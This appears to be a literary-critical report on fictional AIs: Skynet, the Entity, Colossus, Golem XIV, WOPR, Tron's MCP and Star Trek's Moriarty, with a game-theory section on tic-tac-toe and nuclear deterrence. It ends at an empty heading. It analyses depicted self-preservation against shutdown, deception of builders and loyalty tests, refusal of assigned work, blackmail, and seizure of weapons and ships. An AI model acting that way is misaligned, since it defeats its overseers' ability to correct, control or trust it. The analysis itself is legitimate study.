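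In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator explains that Cyberdyne's computers first fly stealth bombers without crews, and perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and in response it launches missiles at Russia. The young John Connor asks why it would attack a country that is now friendly, and the Terminator replies that the Russian counter-attack will get rid of Skynet's enemies in America.

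| | *The Terminator* | *Terminator 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Reese, from what survivors say | A Terminator, from its files |
| What changes in Skynet | A new order of intelligence | Self-awareness after 25 days online |
| What sets off the attack | Skynet classes all humans as a threat | Operators try to shut it down |
| Its motive | Removing the threat | Staying switched on |
| The assigned task | Kept, but with nobody left to defend | Replaced by self-preservation |

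In *The Terminator* (1984), as in *Colossus*, the military lets a machine decide who is a threat, and the machine counts its operators among the threats. But Colossus was built to prevent war, and its goal of peace still requires humanity to survive, while the Skynet that Reese describes seems to have learned to eliminate threats without learning whom it was meant to protect. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives the operators a share of the blame, since they connect Skynet to nuclear weapons and then threaten it by trying to shut it down.

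The Terminator's account in the sequel is more reliable than Reese's, because Skynet built the Terminator, whereas Reese was born after the war and is repeating what he was told. The two accounts can also be combined. An attempted shutdown explains why Skynet attacked when it did, and Reese's account explains why it kept hunting the survivors for decades. Self-defence alone doesn't explain the long hunt very well, because the missiles had presumably killed anyone who could have shut Skynet down.

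### The Entity

By 2019 the *Terminator* series had replaced Skynet with Legion, an AI built for cyberwarfare. The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an AI that American intelligence created to sabotage enemy computer systems. Its creators planted it aboard the Russian submarine *Sevastopol* to undermine the vessel's stealth technology.

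The Entity shows its independence by sinking the submarine. It makes the crew see an enemy vessel that isn't there. They fire a torpedo at it, and the torpedo comes back and hits them. The Entity later spreads through the defence, intelligence and financial networks of the major powers. It can alter anything digital, including live video and the voice on a radio, so nobody can trust what they see on a screen. In one scene, rows of American typists copy intelligence files onto paper.

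The Entity's makers gave it the ability to break into other people's systems, and it uses this to take control of weapons it was never given. Governments help it by trying to control it instead of destroying it. The key to its original source code could be used for either purpose, and almost every official in the first film hopes to use it for control. The hero, Ethan Hunt, is close to alone in thinking that nobody should control the Entity.

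In *The Final Reckoning* the Entity seizes the arsenals of the nuclear powers one after another. It plans to start a nuclear war and survive in a secure data vault in South Africa. The American President's advisers urge her to strike the other nuclear states before the Entity gets control of her missiles too. She takes the missiles offline instead, and Hunt's team traps the Entity on a storage device.

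The Entity's stated reason is the least developed of the five. It acts largely through human followers, and when it shows Hunt the coming war, it explains its plan much more fully than its motive. Its original goal seems to have been replaced, since an American sabotage operation would not involve wiping out humanity, including the Entity's makers. Its methods, however, still come from the assigned task. It deceives sensors, corrupts records and turns weapons against their owners, as its makers intended, but it no longer limits these attacks to enemies. A viewer could argue that it still has its original goal and has only widened its targets, and the films reveal too little of its reasoning to settle the question.

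### Which plots need a conscious machine?

Four of the five stories would still work if each machine kept its intelligence, its plans and its information about itself but had no experiences. *Star Trek* would lose something, though.

Colossus has to be clever to take control, but it doesn't have to be conscious. Its order to prevent war already gives it a motive, and it can get from there to world government by reasoning. Pynadath jokes that it could have done just as well with a single rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." But a computer following only that rule wouldn't have discovered Guardian or seen through the fake triggers. Critics often assume that Colossus is conscious. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* says that it "gains consciousness" soon after exchanging information with Guardian. *Colossus*, an essay on the film hosted by the University of Southern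 California, goes further and attributes the computer's drive for power and self-preservation to its sentience. (The essay also says that Colossus destroys Guardian, but in the film they announce that they have become one.)

The Skynet that Reese describes needs only a bad definition of a threat to attack humanity. The Skynet of *Terminator 2* has to be self-aware, in the limited sense that it represents itself as something its operators can switch off and predicts what will happen if they do. It would launch the same attack whether or not it dreaded being switched off. Characters describe the Entity as sentient, but the plot similarly requires only that it predict people, deceive them and protect its source code.

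M-5 is more of a borderline case. Kirk defeats it by arguing that murder deserves death and that M-5 has committed murder. A machine could draw the conclusion and switch itself off without feeling remorse. But the audience would probably pity it less, and the episode would lose some of its point, which is that Daystrom has passed on his fear and guilt to something that can suffer from them.

AM has to be conscious for Ellison's story to work. An unconscious computer could kill almost everyone on Earth by following a badly written war plan, and it could torture the survivors if somebody had programmed it to. But AM hates people because they made it able to think and want and then shut it up underground. If AM weren't conscious, only the five prisoners would be trapped there, and Ellison would need another reason for AM to keep them alive.

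## What happens when a military computer loses interest in war?

*Golem XIV* is written as a volume of a computer's lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Irving Creve, an MIT scientist who admires the machine, writes a foreword dated 2027, and an unnamed Pentagon spokesman disputes it in an introduction. Two of Golem's lectures follow a page of instructions for first-time visitors, and Creve's colleague Richard Popp closes the book with an afterword dated 2047. Lem published the first part, which runs up to the first lecture, in 1973. Marc E. Heine's English translation of the complete book appeared in *Imaginary Magnitude* in 1985.

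Creve and the spokesman agree on most of the facts, but not on who behaved badly.

### The commission

In Creve's history, the American armed forces first use computers for narrow jobs such as picking targets and processing satellite pictures. As the arms race goes on, they hand over more decisions to the computers because people react too slowly. A freeze on hydrogen bombs should save money, but the Pentagon doesn't want to give up the budget. In the 1980s General Stewart Eagleton proposes a single machine that would take in economic, military, political and social data and continually work out how the United States can stay ahead of everybody else. Congress agrees, and in 1986 the new United States Intellectronical Board (USIB) starts work with $19 billion for its first year.

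The USIB's machine has a bigger job than Colossus, which was supposed to prevent a war. It has to secure American supremacy over the whole planet and the space around it, to the Moon and beyond. The newspapers call the project ULVIC, for "Ultimative Victor".

In *The Investigation*, each side built a larger electronic brain because the other was building one, but in *Golem XIV* the Soviets may not be building anything. Soviet scientists say at several conferences that their country has no such machines, and American intelligence finds no sign of any. The CIA and the Pentagon conclude that the Soviets must be working in the utmost secrecy, so neither the denials nor the lack of evidence can slow the spending.

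### Obedience as an urge

Until about 2000, engineers design every generation of computers themselves. They then start breeding computers, using a national computer network's spare capacity at night to run a speeded-up evolution in which each new "species" of intelligence exists only as a pattern of information. They get through 65 generations in about ten years. When they build two of the results as physical machines, both suffer from chronic indecision, which the engineers call machine neurosis.

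Creve explains the problem by comparing insects with people. An insect is born with all its instructions and can't question them, and computers up to the twentieth generation were like that. A person has to learn how to behave and can later decide to behave differently. A machine meant to devise strategies no general has thought of needs to be more like a person.

According to the Pentagon's spokesman, the builders understood this. They knew they couldn't assemble a mind greater than their own piece by piece, so they tried to make an embryo that would go on developing by itself. He compares this with nuclear fission. If each splitting atom makes *k* others split, on average, then one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* steps. When *k* is 0.9, the reaction has practically died out after 50 steps. When *k* is 1.1, it has grown more than a hundredfold. The spokesman claims that thinking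 machines have a similar threshold, below which a machine can never perfect itself, but he declines to explain the theory. The comparison also has a weakness, because uranium atoms are all about equally easy to split, while each improvement to a mind might be harder to find than the one before.

The USIB therefore wanted a machine that was free to think and certain to obey. It chose values for the machine to serve, including the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and compliance with the President's decisions. It built obedience to these values into the machine's structure instead of teaching them as ethics, presumably because a pupil who can follow a moral argument can also reject it. Evolution builds in drives the same way, and Creve points out that a person can change his whole outlook on life but can't get rid of his sexual urge by deciding to.

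That is true, but it isn't very reassuring. Having a drive doesn't determine what someone will do about it. Monks still feel sexual desire but live without sex, and hunger strikers refuse food.

Professor Eldon Patch tells a scientific congress that a computer prepared in this way may cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the study of values) and become able to question every principle its makers instilled. He adds that if it can't oppose a command directly, it will find a roundabout way. The USIB and the White House spokesman ridicule his paper, and a campaign to discredit Patch treats his claim as one more irrational fear of computers.

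Predictions of a machine takeover are common in Lem's story. A best-seller by a sociologist called Lickey predicts that the American strategic computer will subjugate humanity, perhaps in secret partnership with a Russian computer, which is more or less the plot of *Colossus*. Lickey's book sells far better than Patch's duller warning, which turns out to be right.

### Why the tests gave false comfort

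Test results also support the government's case. In 2019 an institute in Illinois produces ETHOR BIS, a computer of "unimpeachable morals" that keeps its values through every attempt to subvert them. A year later the White House's advisers get Golem I (General Operator, Long-range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling), and nobody demonstrates against it. In the same year Golem VI commands the Atlantic alliance's manoeuvres and defeats an imaginary enemy led by some of West Point's best graduates.

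These results revealed little about the machines that came later, though nothing in the book suggests they were faked. If a computer crosses Patch's threshold by becoming more intelligent, a less intelligent one can pass every test without showing where the threshold is. The Pentagon wasn't satisfied even with Golem VI. It was paying for a strategist with more than 1,900 times a human's capacity for information, so its evidence of obedience came from machines it already planned to replace.

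Golem XIV also hid how it was changing. The spokesman complains that it gradually turned from its builders' machine into its own builder and told nobody. Before a committee of Congress, Golem compared itself to Daedalus, who didn't tell his captor, King Minos, about "certain properties of feather and wax". While Golem was changing, a test of its loyalty would have shown the builders whatever it wanted them to see.

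Creve thinks trying to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was far worse than Golem's deception. The spokesman replies that the builders only wanted to keep as much control as possible, and would have been irresponsible madmen if they hadn't. Both have a point. Golem harms nobody, but its makers couldn't have known it wouldn't, and it deliberately kept them from finding out.

### Four refusals and a bill for $276 billion

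In 2023, Golem XII is serving as chief of the general staff during a crisis in Patagonia. After a routine assessment of General Oliver's intelligence, it refuses to work with him. During the inquiry that follows, it gravely insults three members of a Senate commission. After several more clashes, the authorities dismantle it.

Golem XIII never leaves the factory, where its makers find an incurable "schizophrenic defect". Golem XIV takes nearly two years to set up. It objects the first time it has to help with the annual plans for nuclear attack, then declares that it is indifferent to American power in general.

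The USIB puts its last hopes in Honest Annie, whose second name is short for "annihilator". Annie accepts nine months of instruction, then cuts itself off from the outside world and stops answering questions. The authorities suspect its builders of sabotage.

The Army turns out to have secretly built another machine, Supermaster. It tells a joint session of two congressional commissions that geopolitics is nothing compared with ontology, the philosophical study of what exists, and that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace. A General Walker tries to attack the machine.

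Not all of these machines lose interest in war. Golem XII objects to working for a fool, a complaint a keen strategist might make. Supermaster has a view about how to keep the peace, which bears on its assigned task even though it isn't the answer the Army wanted. Annie gives no reason. Only Golem XIV plainly says that war doesn't matter to it, which makes it the clearest case of a goal being replaced.

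The scandal ruins several political careers, and newspapers say GOLEM stands for "Government's Lamentable Expenditure of Money". An unidentified person in the Pentagon orders troops to dismantle Golem XIV and Annie, but the guards won't let them in. The Attorney General plans to prosecute the USIB's executive committee and the designers. The court finds that what happened was the inevitable result of the evolution of artificial intelligence, not hostile or anti-American activity. As Creve sums it up, the United States has spent $276 billion on a set of philosophers who run on light. The Pentagon finally lends Golem XIV and Annie permanently to MIT.

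### Reason with nobody behind it

Researchers at MIT find Golem difficult to deal with. It doesn't answer illogical questions and sometimes ends a session without explanation. When it wants to, it can model a visitor's mind well enough to predict what he will say much later. An indicator in the conference room shows what fraction of Golem is taking part, usually between a hundredth and a tenth.

Creve insists that Golem is not a human brain the size of a building. It lacks the parts of the brain that produce emotion. It can imitate any feeling, and says openly that it does so because people then understand it more accurately. It can take on any personality it likes. The only trait Creve finds that it shares with people is curiosity.

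A group of European philosophers asks how Golem can call itself Nobody and still say "I". Golem replies that it isn't an intelligent person but an Intelligence, just as water isn't the same sort of thing as the Amazon or the Baltic. It uses "I" because the language people gave it works that way.

Golem's case for this begins with evolution. Animals had individual characters and an instinct to stay alive long before any of them could reason, and reason developed to help them survive. If it began as an aid to those older traits, it can in principle exist without them. Golem says people never noticed this because they had only encountered reason inside a body, and so the pioneers of AI kept looking for a person in the machine.

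Golem then explains why it has no love and doesn't want any. It says people know surprisingly little about their own insides. They can hear a leaf fall but can't feel the arteries of their own hearts. Because an animal doesn't know why its body needs water or offspring, evolution has to steer it with pleasure and pain, and love is part of the same system. Golem claims that nothing inside it is hidden from it, so it doesn't need to be steered this way.

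Finally, Golem argues that a personality would hold it back, and that "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it". Someone thinking hard about a problem forgets himself, and Golem asks its audience to imagine that state taken much further.

The evolutionary argument supports the possibility of reason without personality, but doesn't show that Golem is an example of it. The argument from concentration is weaker. A mathematician absorbed in a problem may forget herself, but she chose the problem, and her other desires will return. Golem also seems to have preferences, since it chooses its guests, makes jokes and puts off its departure. Golem answers that a choice can come from calculation instead of individuality, and that there can be "good will behind which stands no one". But choosing by calculation requires a standard for ranking results, and Golem doesn't explain where it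 got its standard.

Its account of human drives helps explain why the USIB's safeguard failed. People struggle to shake off their urges partly because they can't see how the urges work or rebuild the parts of the brain that produce them. Golem can see into itself and, according to the instructions for visitors, has rebuilt itself repeatedly. The designers copied the drive into a machine without the ignorance that makes it effective in people. But Golem also had to want to change, because knowledge alone wouldn't have freed it, just as understanding the chemistry of hunger doesn't stop a doctor from getting hungry.

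In this report's terms, Golem has intelligence, self-awareness and agency. It is less clear whether Golem is conscious. It talks about introspection as though it experiences something, but it also says it feels none of the emotions it displays.

### Zones of silence

Golem puts minds on a scale on which the human brain is zero and animals have negative values. As a mind grows more intelligent, it periodically enters what Golem calls a zone of silence, where its old way of working has broken down and the next one isn't running yet. Natural evolution can't cross these zones, because an animal whose brain stops working dies, so a mind can only get through by rebuilding itself.

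Golem did this by dividing itself in two, so that one part could reconstruct the other, and it kept an emergency program ready to revive it. It later realised that the program couldn't have worked, because the change is partly irreversible, and it admits to having had "more luck than sense".

Golem says that no mind can tell beforehand whether a zone is a tunnel or a trap, because only a mind that has already reached the next stage has the knowledge needed to plan it. It compares this to a club whose membership fee is always more than the applicant has in his pocket. It also compares it to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The resemblance is loose, since Gödel's theorem concerns proofs within a fixed system and doesn't address whether a mind can design a better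 one. Golem says that its claim "can be precisely demonstrated" but doesn't demonstrate it.

This theory gives a different explanation of the Golem series. Golem XIV says that Golem XIII went deeper into the first zone than it did, rose higher and got stuck, and wasn't schizophrenic. Annie is one zone above Golem XIV and has almost stopped speaking even to it. Annie keeps working without an electricity supply because it can release nuclear energy by thinking in the right way. Golem XIV expects that listeners who understand this won't believe it.

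The audience wants to know whether Annie could do the same at a distance and on a large scale. Golem assures them that it could. Annie sees no reason to, but that isn't much of a safeguard, because nobody at MIT knows what might give it a reason or could do anything about it.

In the first lecture, Golem illustrates the choice people face with a fable about a signpost that reads, in part, "Turn left and forfeit your head. Turn right and perish." People can accept the discoveries of a greater intelligence without being able to understand them, and remain its wards forever. Or they can increase their own intelligence, which means giving up their bodies and most of what makes them human. They can also stay as they are, but Golem expects that they would feel like prisoners.

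Golem has chosen to stay at its present level, partly because every route to a higher one rules out others. Early in the second lecture, it mentions that it will soon leave. Creve had hoped to end the book with Golem's answers to yes-or-no questions, but Popp reports in the afterword that Golem abruptly stopped communicating, and nobody knows why. The summary on Lem.pl calls this an "inexplicable departure".

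The lecture allows for at least three explanations of Golem's silence, which people in the conference room could not tell apart. Golem may have reached the next level, where people can no longer follow it, or it may have died on the way. Or it may have decided that talking was pointless, since it says that a much greater mind has to simplify its thoughts until they lose their meaning and is then inclined to keep quiet.

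### Which opinions are Lem's?

In his comments on the book, Lem accepts some of Golem's opinions and rejects others, though Golem is so eloquent that readers can easily mistake its views for Lem's own.

Lem agrees with much of what Golem says about the accidental origin of humanity. In the first lecture, Golem argues that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, and that evolution's later products are worse than its earlier ones. An alga turns sunlight directly into living matter, while an eagle has to eat mice that have eaten plants. The eagle is more complicated, but its way of getting energy is cruder. It survives natural selection anyway because it only has to breed. Lem says that the idea that individuals serve the code is his own, that Golem exaggerates it, and that he published it three years before Richard Dawkins described the selfishness of genes.

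Lem doesn't share Golem's belief that human emotions and the morality of the Gospels are redundant. He never recommended that people abandon their humanity to become more intelligent, and he thinks nobody could seriously express that view. He describes himself as a misanthrope, though less of one than Golem, and compares the book to a projector that enlarges his views. He adds that Golem's parting from humanity shouldn't be taken entirely seriously.

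In these remarks he doesn't say whether an intelligent machine will inevitably reject its orders. The book's most quotable statement of that idea comes from a witness in court, not from Golem or the author.

### Can the highest intelligence be a servant?

The witness is a Professor Hyssen, who testifies that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave". The remark is very convenient for the defendants. If the machines were always going to refuse, then nobody at the USIB is to blame for wasting the money. It needs support from elsewhere in the book, and put together, the argument depends on four premises:

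1. A machine that can outthink every human strategist has to be able to learn and to revise its own methods.
2. A machine that can revise its methods can also question the values its makers gave it.
3. No built-in drive can stop it from acting on its doubts, because it can find a way round the drive or rebuild itself.
4. When it does question those values, it will find them not worth serving.

Creve's comparison between insects and people supports the first premise, and Patch's paper supports the second and third. But Patch is more careful than Hyssen, because he says that a machine *may* cross the threshold, not that every sufficiently intelligent machine must.

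The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which the book supports least. Being able to question a value isn't a reason to give it up. A mother can learn why evolution made her love her children and still love them. The premise also conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, a machine far more intelligent than Golem could plan American victories for its whole existence without finding the work beneath it.

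Golem's best evidence on the other side is the human race. In its first lecture, Golem says that the brain first served the genetic code by keeping bodies alive and reproducing, but that as brains became more intelligent, humans began to follow purposes of their own. Judged by its original purpose, the brain was a failure, as Golem was for the Pentagon, since "someone who produces a rocket when intending to make a shovel is a bungler".

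People have escaped much of what natural selection favours. They use contraception, and some take vows of celibacy. But most people who use contraception still have sex, so they have kept a drive that evolution gave them and dropped the result it used to produce. The human case shows that an intelligent product may not serve the purpose behind its design, but not that intelligence replaces every inherited drive with pure thought.

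Golem might be less of an exception than it thinks. It has kept its curiosity, which a military strategist would need to study its enemies and discover new plans. If the designers encouraged curiosity for that reason, Golem may have kept one part of its training and lost the rest. Lem never says so, but this reading would address the difficulty that Samuel's argument raised by giving the machine a source for its new purpose. It would also make the outcome a matter of luck, because a strategist also needs to be competitive, and a machine that had kept that trait instead would have been much worse for people to deal with.

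### The designer's joke and the artificial insect

Arthur C. Clarke had already written about a military computer that won't do its job in "The Pacifist" (1956), one of the tall tales that his character Harry Purvis tells in a London pub. An overbearing general supervises the construction of a giant computer for solving strategic problems and makes life miserable for the scientist in charge, whom Purvis calls Dr Milquetoast. The finished machine is good at mathematics, but when anyone gives it a military problem, it prints insults about the general.

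The refusal is entirely Milquetoast's work. The machine has no opinion about war or generals, and when it appears to rebel, it is obeying its programmer. Samuel could have cited it in his reply to Wiener. The American authorities in *Golem XIV* also look for a human culprit, and suspect Honest Annie's builders of sabotage. They would probably have preferred to find one, because they could have arrested him and ordered another machine.

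Lem later imagined armed forces that avoid the problem by giving up on intelligence. "Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century", published in English in *One Human Minute* (1986), is written as a description of a military history from the future. Its planners realise that most of what soldiers do needs no great intellect, since insects find their way, build and fight with tiny nervous systems. They stop trying to build artificial minds and settle for artificial instinct. Swarms of tiny, cheap weapons called synsects (synthetic insects) replace human armies.

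In *Golem XIV*, Creve regards insect-like machines as a primitive stage that engineers had to leave behind. The later planners deliberately return to it. A synsect never comes near Patch's threshold, so it can't become bored with strategy or decide that a general is stupid.

This solves the problem of disobedience but makes war harder to recognise. Weapons too small to notice can do damage that looks like a natural disaster, so a country with a failed harvest or an epidemic may not know whether anyone has attacked it. The Pentagon lost $276 billion on Golem XIV, but it learned what the machine was doing from the machine itself.

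## What happens when a machine is built to win a game?

Golem's makers wanted American supremacy, which nobody could define exactly. A game is easier to specify because its rules define winning. But the rules don't cover what a player does outside the game, and in fiction, machines built for games have strangled an inventor, blackmailed an executive and dismantled the Earth.

### Moxon's automaton

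In Bierce's *Moxon's Master* (Standard Ebooks edition), the narrator asks his friend Moxon, an inventor, whether he seriously believes that machines think. Moxon eventually answers that "a machine thinks about the work that it is doing".

Moxon argues that a dictionary definition of "machine" also fits human beings, who certainly think. A climbing vine in his garden grew towards a stake, changed direction whenever he moved the stake, and eventually climbed a tree instead. He takes this as proof that plants are conscious, and he sees the same intelligence in atoms that arrange themselves into a crystal. He says that all matter is alive and that a machine absorbs some of its maker's intelligence and purpose, especially if it is complex and does complex work. He adds that "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm."

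The vine has a little agency, but changing direction doesn't show that it feels anything. The dictionary definition shows only that somebody defined a word loosely. And if all matter is conscious, so is the poker in Moxon's fireplace, so consciousness can't explain why a chess-playing machine would attack him and a poker wouldn't. The idea of absorbed purpose is more useful to the story. Like Samuel, Moxon thinks that a machine gets its purposes from its maker, but he doesn't think this will keep it obedient.

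The narrator leaves, comes back the same night and finds Moxon playing chess by candlelight against a squat figure in a crimson fez. Moxon hardly looks at the board. He is watching his opponent, which shrugs as if irritated and bangs the table. Moxon calls checkmate and quickly steps behind his chair. The automaton begins to whirr and shake, then lunges across the table and strangles him. In a flash of light, the narrator sees on its painted face "an expression of tranquil and profound thought".

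The automaton was supposed to win by checkmate, and killing Moxon afterwards can't change the result. If the automaton wants anything, it is probably revenge, which would mean its original goal has been replaced. But the whirring reminds the narrator of a mechanism that has escaped from some controlling part, so the machine may simply have broken down. Its calm expression is painted on, so it isn't evidence for either reading.

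A man may have been hidden inside Bierce's automaton, as one was in Kempelen's chess player. Library of America's *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018) describes how Kempelen's operator followed the game through magnetic pieces and worked the figure's arm with a pantograph, a linkage that copies movements. Bierce's automaton sits on what looks like a box, with its legs out of sight. Only one other person, a metalworker called Haley, is allowed into the workshop. Haley rescues the narrator when the house burns down, and when the narrator says that the automaton murdered Moxon, Haley gravely asks, "Do you know that?" The narrator says he saw it happen, but admits that many years later he would answer less confidently. The scholar S. T. Joshi, quoted in Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)*, counts this among the earliest stories that genuinely deal with artificial intelligence, although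 Haley may have been operating the automaton.

### WOPR plays Global Thermonuclear War

*WarGames* begins with a surprise drill in which many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. The engineer John McKittrick argues for taking the officers out of the silos, and the military gives control of the missiles to WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer that runs simulated wars all day and learns from the results. Its designer, Stephen Falken, has retired to an island. He named the program Joshua, after his dead son, and taught it ordinary games as well as war.

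David Lightman, a schoolboy in Seattle, dials into WOPR while looking for unreleased computer games. He guesses the password, chooses "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list that also includes chess and poker, and plays the Soviet side. On the screens at the US air defence headquarters, WOPR's simulation looks like a real attack. David hangs up, but WOPR keeps playing. When he reaches it again, it tells him its primary goal is "to win the game", and it replies "What's the difference?" when he asks whether this is a game or real.

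In *WarGames*, the computer WOPR handles simulated and real missiles as the same kind of data, and its rule for winning doesn't distinguish between them. Norbert Wiener had worried that a war machine might learn from a bad rule for victory. Even a good rule wouldn't have made WOPR safe, because the engineers connected the computer they used to simulate wars to real missiles.

The generals want a plan that leaves the United States as well off as possible after a Soviet attack, but WOPR is trying to finish David's game and win it. Falken persuades the commanding general to hold his fire until he has evidence of damage, and the targeted bases report that they are unharmed. WOPR then starts working out the launch codes itself. Nobody dares to unplug it, because its silence would register at the silos as the destruction of the headquarters and trigger a launch.

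David and Falken get WOPR to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against itself by setting the number of players to zero, and it draws game after game. It then finds the launch codes, but before firing it simulates its war plans, and each one ends with "WINNER: NONE". WOPR calls nuclear war a strange game in which "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and offers Falken a game of chess.

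### Why noughts and crosses is always a draw

Working backwards from finished games confirms WOPR's first result. A finished game is worth +1 if crosses have won, −1 if noughts have won and 0 if nobody has. If crosses move next, an unfinished position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it, because crosses will choose their best move. If noughts move next, it takes the lowest.

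In this position, noughts are about to move:

```
 X | O | X
---+---+---
 O | O | X
---+---+---
   | X |
```

If noughts play in the bottom left corner, crosses complete the right-hand column, and the move scores +1. If they play in the bottom right corner, crosses fill the last square without making a line, and the move scores 0. Noughts choose the lower number, so the position is worth 0.

A computer can repeat this all the way back to the empty board, but we can find most of the answer by hand. Suppose noughts had a method that always won. Crosses could make any first move and then use that method as if they were playing second, since an extra cross on the board never hurts them. Both sides would then win the same game, which is impossible, so crosses can always get at least a draw.

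Noughts can also always get a draw. Crosses have only three different opening moves, the centre, a corner or the middle of an edge, because the other squares are rotations of these. Noughts can safely answer the centre with a corner, and the other two with the centre. Neither side can force a win, so the value of the game is zero when both play their best.

Tic-tac-toe is a draw when both sides play perfectly, but only 46,080 of the 255,168 possible games, about 18 per cent, end that way. If WOPR had moved at random, most of its games would have had a winner. Larger games are much harder to solve. Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is also a draw with perfect play, but nobody yet knows whether the same is true of chess.

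### From noughts and crosses to missiles

Applying this result to nuclear war requires several more assumptions, including a different meaning for a draw. A drawn game of noughts and crosses leaves both players as well off as before, so a value of zero is no reason to refuse to play. But a nuclear war without a winner could kill most of the people in both countries. WOPR's conclusion follows only if both sides would prefer peace to that war.

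We can show this with invented numbers. Suppose peace is worth 0 to each country, destruction is worth −100, and a country that is attacked always destroys its attacker. Each box lists the American result first and the Soviet result second.

| | Soviet Union doesn't strike first | Soviet Union strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| **United States doesn't strike first** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **United States strikes first** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

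Neither side in a nuclear war can gain by striking first, whatever the other does. Unlike in noughts and crosses, one side's loss isn't the other's gain. The best result requires both sides to hold back, so a country can't avoid a nuclear war by itself.

The numbers also depend on enough weapons surviving a first strike. If an American attack could destroy nearly all the Soviet missiles and submarines, the bottom left box might be +10 for the United States and −100 for the Soviet Union. By this scoring alone, striking first would then be the better choice for the United States. WOPR's plans would show this only if it correctly estimated how many weapons would survive.

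The assumption of best play is also doubtful. Players of noughts and crosses take turns and can see the whole board, but a government may have only minutes to decide whether the missiles on its screens are real. The crisis in *WarGames* starts because the Americans get this wrong. We can't work out how often real players will make such mistakes by calculating what perfect players would do.

The hardest problem is retaliation. Once a country has lost everything, firing back gains it nothing, since its payoff in the table is −100 either way. If WOPR has learned that launching is always futile, it might decide not to retaliate. If the Soviet government found out, it would lose its main reason, according to the table, for not attacking. WOPR could avoid this by refusing to strike first while still threatening to retaliate, but the film ends before anyone asks which policy it has chosen. People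 can agree with the film that nobody should start a nuclear war without accepting noughts and crosses as proof.

### Has WOPR become conscious?

The film describes WOPR only as learning. Falken says he wanted the computer to learn from mistakes that people couldn't risk making, but he could never teach it futility. IMDb's plot summary of *WarGames* similarly describes the draws as forcing the computer to learn futility.

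WOPR has to learn a lot from a children's game. Samuel's checkers program responded to repeated defeats by changing how it scored positions, and a program built only to win might respond to a thousand draws by playing a thousand more games. WOPR has to realise that no way of playing will ever win, then suspect that the same is true of war. It can test the first idea by going through every possible game, but it can test the second only on the war plans it has already devised, and it may have missed one that would win.

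WOPR could do all of this without feeling anything, though its name and voice encourage the audience to think of it as a child, and Falken speaks to it almost like a father. It doesn't need much self-awareness either, since it never tries to protect itself and makes no plans beyond the current game. It also keeps its goal until the end. It drops the war because nobody can win it, and proposes another game.

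### The Master Control Program

The villain of Disney's *Tron* (1982) is the Master Control Program, which runs the computers of a software company called ENCOM. An elderly program named Dumont says he remembers when it was "just a chess program".

The MCP grew by taking over other programs and their abilities. It tells Ed Dillinger, the executive who wrote it, that it has become 2,415 times smarter since then. Dillinger built his career on video games he stole from Kevin Flynn, and the MCP threatens to expose him if he interferes. It plans to break into the Pentagon and the Kremlin because it is "bored with corporations" and thinks it can run things 900 to 1,200 times better than any human. Inside the computer, where programs look like people, it forces captured programs to fight in deadly games, including one that calculates compound interest and one that works in insurance. Flynn and Tron,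 a security program written to monitor the MCP, destroy it from inside.

A chess program wins by checkmate, but the MCP wants control of every system it can reach and doesn't seem to play chess any more. It might have started collecting computing power to improve its game, since computing power, like M-5's survival, is useful for almost any goal. But the film explains little about the change beyond Dumont's remark, so "goal replaced" is the safer label.

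The MCP's boredom suggests that it is conscious, but that doesn't make it special, because even the insurance program takes pride in its work and fears death. The world inside ENCOM's computer is rather like Moxon's universe, where everything is alive, so Tron doesn't need a scene in which the MCP becomes conscious.

### An opponent for Data

In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the android officer Data plays Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, a room that creates solid, interactive simulations. He has memorised all the Holmes stories, so he solves each mystery at once and spoils it for his friend Geordi La Forge. The ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, bets that Data couldn't solve a mystery he hadn't read. La Forge asks the computer for a new mystery, with an opponent capable of defeating Data.

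Geordi asks the computer for an opponent who can defeat Data, when he means one who can defeat Holmes. A clever Victorian criminal could defeat Holmes, but Data has an android's mind and knows that he is in a simulation. The computer therefore makes Professor Moriarty intelligent enough to challenge Data, and Moriarty soon discovers the simulation's control panel. He learns about the ship, kidnaps Pulaski and gains some control over the *Enterprise*.

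Moriarty is supposed to win by leaving Data with a mystery he can't solve, but he quickly becomes more interested in his own survival. He tells Captain Picard that he is no longer the villain of the stories and wants to go on existing, outside the holodeck if possible. Picard says that holodeck matter can't survive outside, and promises to store Moriarty until somebody finds a way for him to leave. Moriarty then gives back control of the ship.

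In "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), a crewman accidentally activates Moriarty again. Moriarty says he was sometimes aware while in storage, and he is angry that nobody has helped him. He traps Picard, Data and the crewman in a simulation of the *Enterprise*, where he seems to walk out of the holodeck by willpower and gets the ship's command codes from Picard. Data detects the trick when the simulated La Forge uses the wrong hand. Picard then builds another simulation inside Moriarty's, in which Moriarty and the woman he loves seem to leave the ship in a shuttle. They will live out their lives in a small memory device, believing they are free.

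In these episodes, the ship's computer keeps its goal and does exactly what La Forge asked, but Moriarty, the opponent it creates, replaces his original goal with a new one. La Forge asked for an opponent able to defeat Data without saying what that ability could be used for, so the computer made someone who could also defeat Data in other contests, including one for control of a starship.

Moriarty's new goal depends more on his being conscious than WOPR's does on its being conscious. Picard's promise creates an obligation to Moriarty only if Moriarty can suffer from being stored or benefit from being released. The crew take Moriarty's word that he has experiences, although the computer designed him to be convincing.

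### Jane and the game for cadets

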